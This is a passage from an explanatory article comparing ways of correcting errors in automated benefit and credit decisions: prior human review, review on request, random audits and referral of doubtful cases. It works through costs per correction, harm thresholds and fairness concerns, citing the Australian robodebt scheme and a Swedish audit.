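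Officials can also overturn correct decisions. If they overturn just 0.7% of the 980,000 correct decisions in the example, they create 6,860 new errors while correcting 6,000. The experiments in which people overruled sound advice suggest that this is a serious risk. Officials who can overturn only the software's refusals can't create wrong refusals, but they can still approve people who don't qualify.

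The results of review on request depend mostly on how many people ask for it. If only 1% of people with a wrong decision ask, the agency corrects 160 errors at €540 each. If 37.5% ask, it corrects 6,000, as many as under prior review, for a total of €378,400. Clearer letters might achieve part of that increase, but they would also prompt requests from people whose decisions were correct. Even if 2% of those people asked, ten times as many as before, each correction would cost only €181, provided that 37.5% of people with a wrong decision also asked. But that is far above the share of people who appealed in Michigan's fraud cases.

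A random audit is best at finding common faults. A fault behind half the errors would affect about ten of the 1,000 sampled cases and be hard to miss. But if a fault affects only 200 people in a million, the audit has about an 18% chance of including any of them, so its discovery may depend on somebody complaining. The auditors must also check decisions against the law rather than the agency's own instructions. An auditor who accepted income averaging would have judged most robodebts correct.

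The last input is the harm an error causes. The next table shows the harm each method prevents minus its cost, assuming a correction undoes all the harm.

| Method | €100 per error | €200 per error | €1,500 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every case | −€6.1 million | −€5.5 million | +€2.3 million |
| Review on request | −€38,000 | +€42,000 | +€1.1 million |
| Random audit, unrelated errors | −€38,000 | −€36,000 | −€10,000 |
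| Random audit, one shared cause | +€1.2 million | +€3.2 million | +€29.2 million |

If the agency has to choose between prior review and review on request, prior review is better once an error does more than about €1,260 of harm. This explains why an organisation and its customers can disagree strongly about the same figures. If Ana's bank faced these costs and counted only its €200 of lost profit, it would choose review on request, but it would review every case first if it also counted Ana's €1,300.

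Delay makes little difference to this threshold. If a review on request comes so late that it undoes only half the harm, the threshold falls to about €1,170. The main weakness of review on request in the example is that 95% of the people with a wrong decision never ask for one. For a family that loses its home while waiting, however, the delay is the main problem.

The agency can also combine the methods. Finding faults takes less work with requested cases, because about 34% of them contain an error, compared with 2% of a random sample. If officials record why each decision was wrong, the 800 corrections may reveal a fault that affects thousands of other decisions. Australia's department had this kind of information from the tribunal and didn't act on it. But requests won't reveal errors that people can't notice, so the agency still needs the random sample.

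### Referring only the doubtful cases

Prior review becomes much cheaper if the software can pick out the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose it refers 50,000 of the million cases to officials, and these contain 12,000 of the 20,000 errors. Spending half an hour on each referred case would cost €1 million in total. If the extra time raises the catch rate to 60%, officials correct 7,200 errors at €139 each. That is more errors than they corrected by spending ten minutes on every case, at 15% of the cost.

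The saving depends on how well the software selects cases. If it chose 50,000 at random, they would contain only 1,000 errors, and each correction would cost €1,667. The other 8,000 errors also get no prior review, however good the officials are. Ana's case would probably be among them, so the agency would still need to offer review on request for people like her.

A simpler rule is to refer every refusal to an official. If the software would refuse 100,000 people and all 20,000 errors are among them, reviewing each refusal for ten minutes would cost €667,000. At a catch rate of 30%, officials would again correct 6,000 errors, now at €111 each. Reviewing the 900,000 approvals as well would add €6 million and help none of the people wrongly refused.

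Agencies can also refer too many cases to officials. Riksrevisionen found that Swedish officials handled some learner's permit applications only because the system treated a declared medical diagnosis as a discrepancy, even though the diagnosis was no reason to refuse a permit. Changing this would have freed officials for harder cases, but the agency would have had to pay for the reprogramming first.

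### What the calculation leaves out

The example includes officials' time but not applicants' time. If each of the 2,960 people who ask for a review spends two hours finding documents and telephoning, they spend 5,920 hours in total, twice as long as the officials. An agency's accounts would record shifting this burden to applicants as a saving, but Open Rights Group's *Removing the right to human review*, a response to a proposal to abolish the British Article 22, describes it as fundamentally unfair.

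An average also doesn't show who is harmed most. Wrongly refusing €200 annoys one applicant but deprives another of a month's food, and the second may be less able to write a letter of complaint. If mostly people with time and education ask for a review, the 800 corrections may go to those who needed them least.

Dignity and the right to be heard are harder to measure. Prior review doesn't necessarily give applicants a hearing, since an official can read a file for ten minutes without contacting them. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lists human intervention and the chance to make representations as separate safeguards.

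Random audits may correct the most decisions, but they give almost nobody a hearing. A bank in Dublin or Manchester that never let refused applicants speak to an employee would be breaking the law, even if it audited its software carefully and made very few mistakes.
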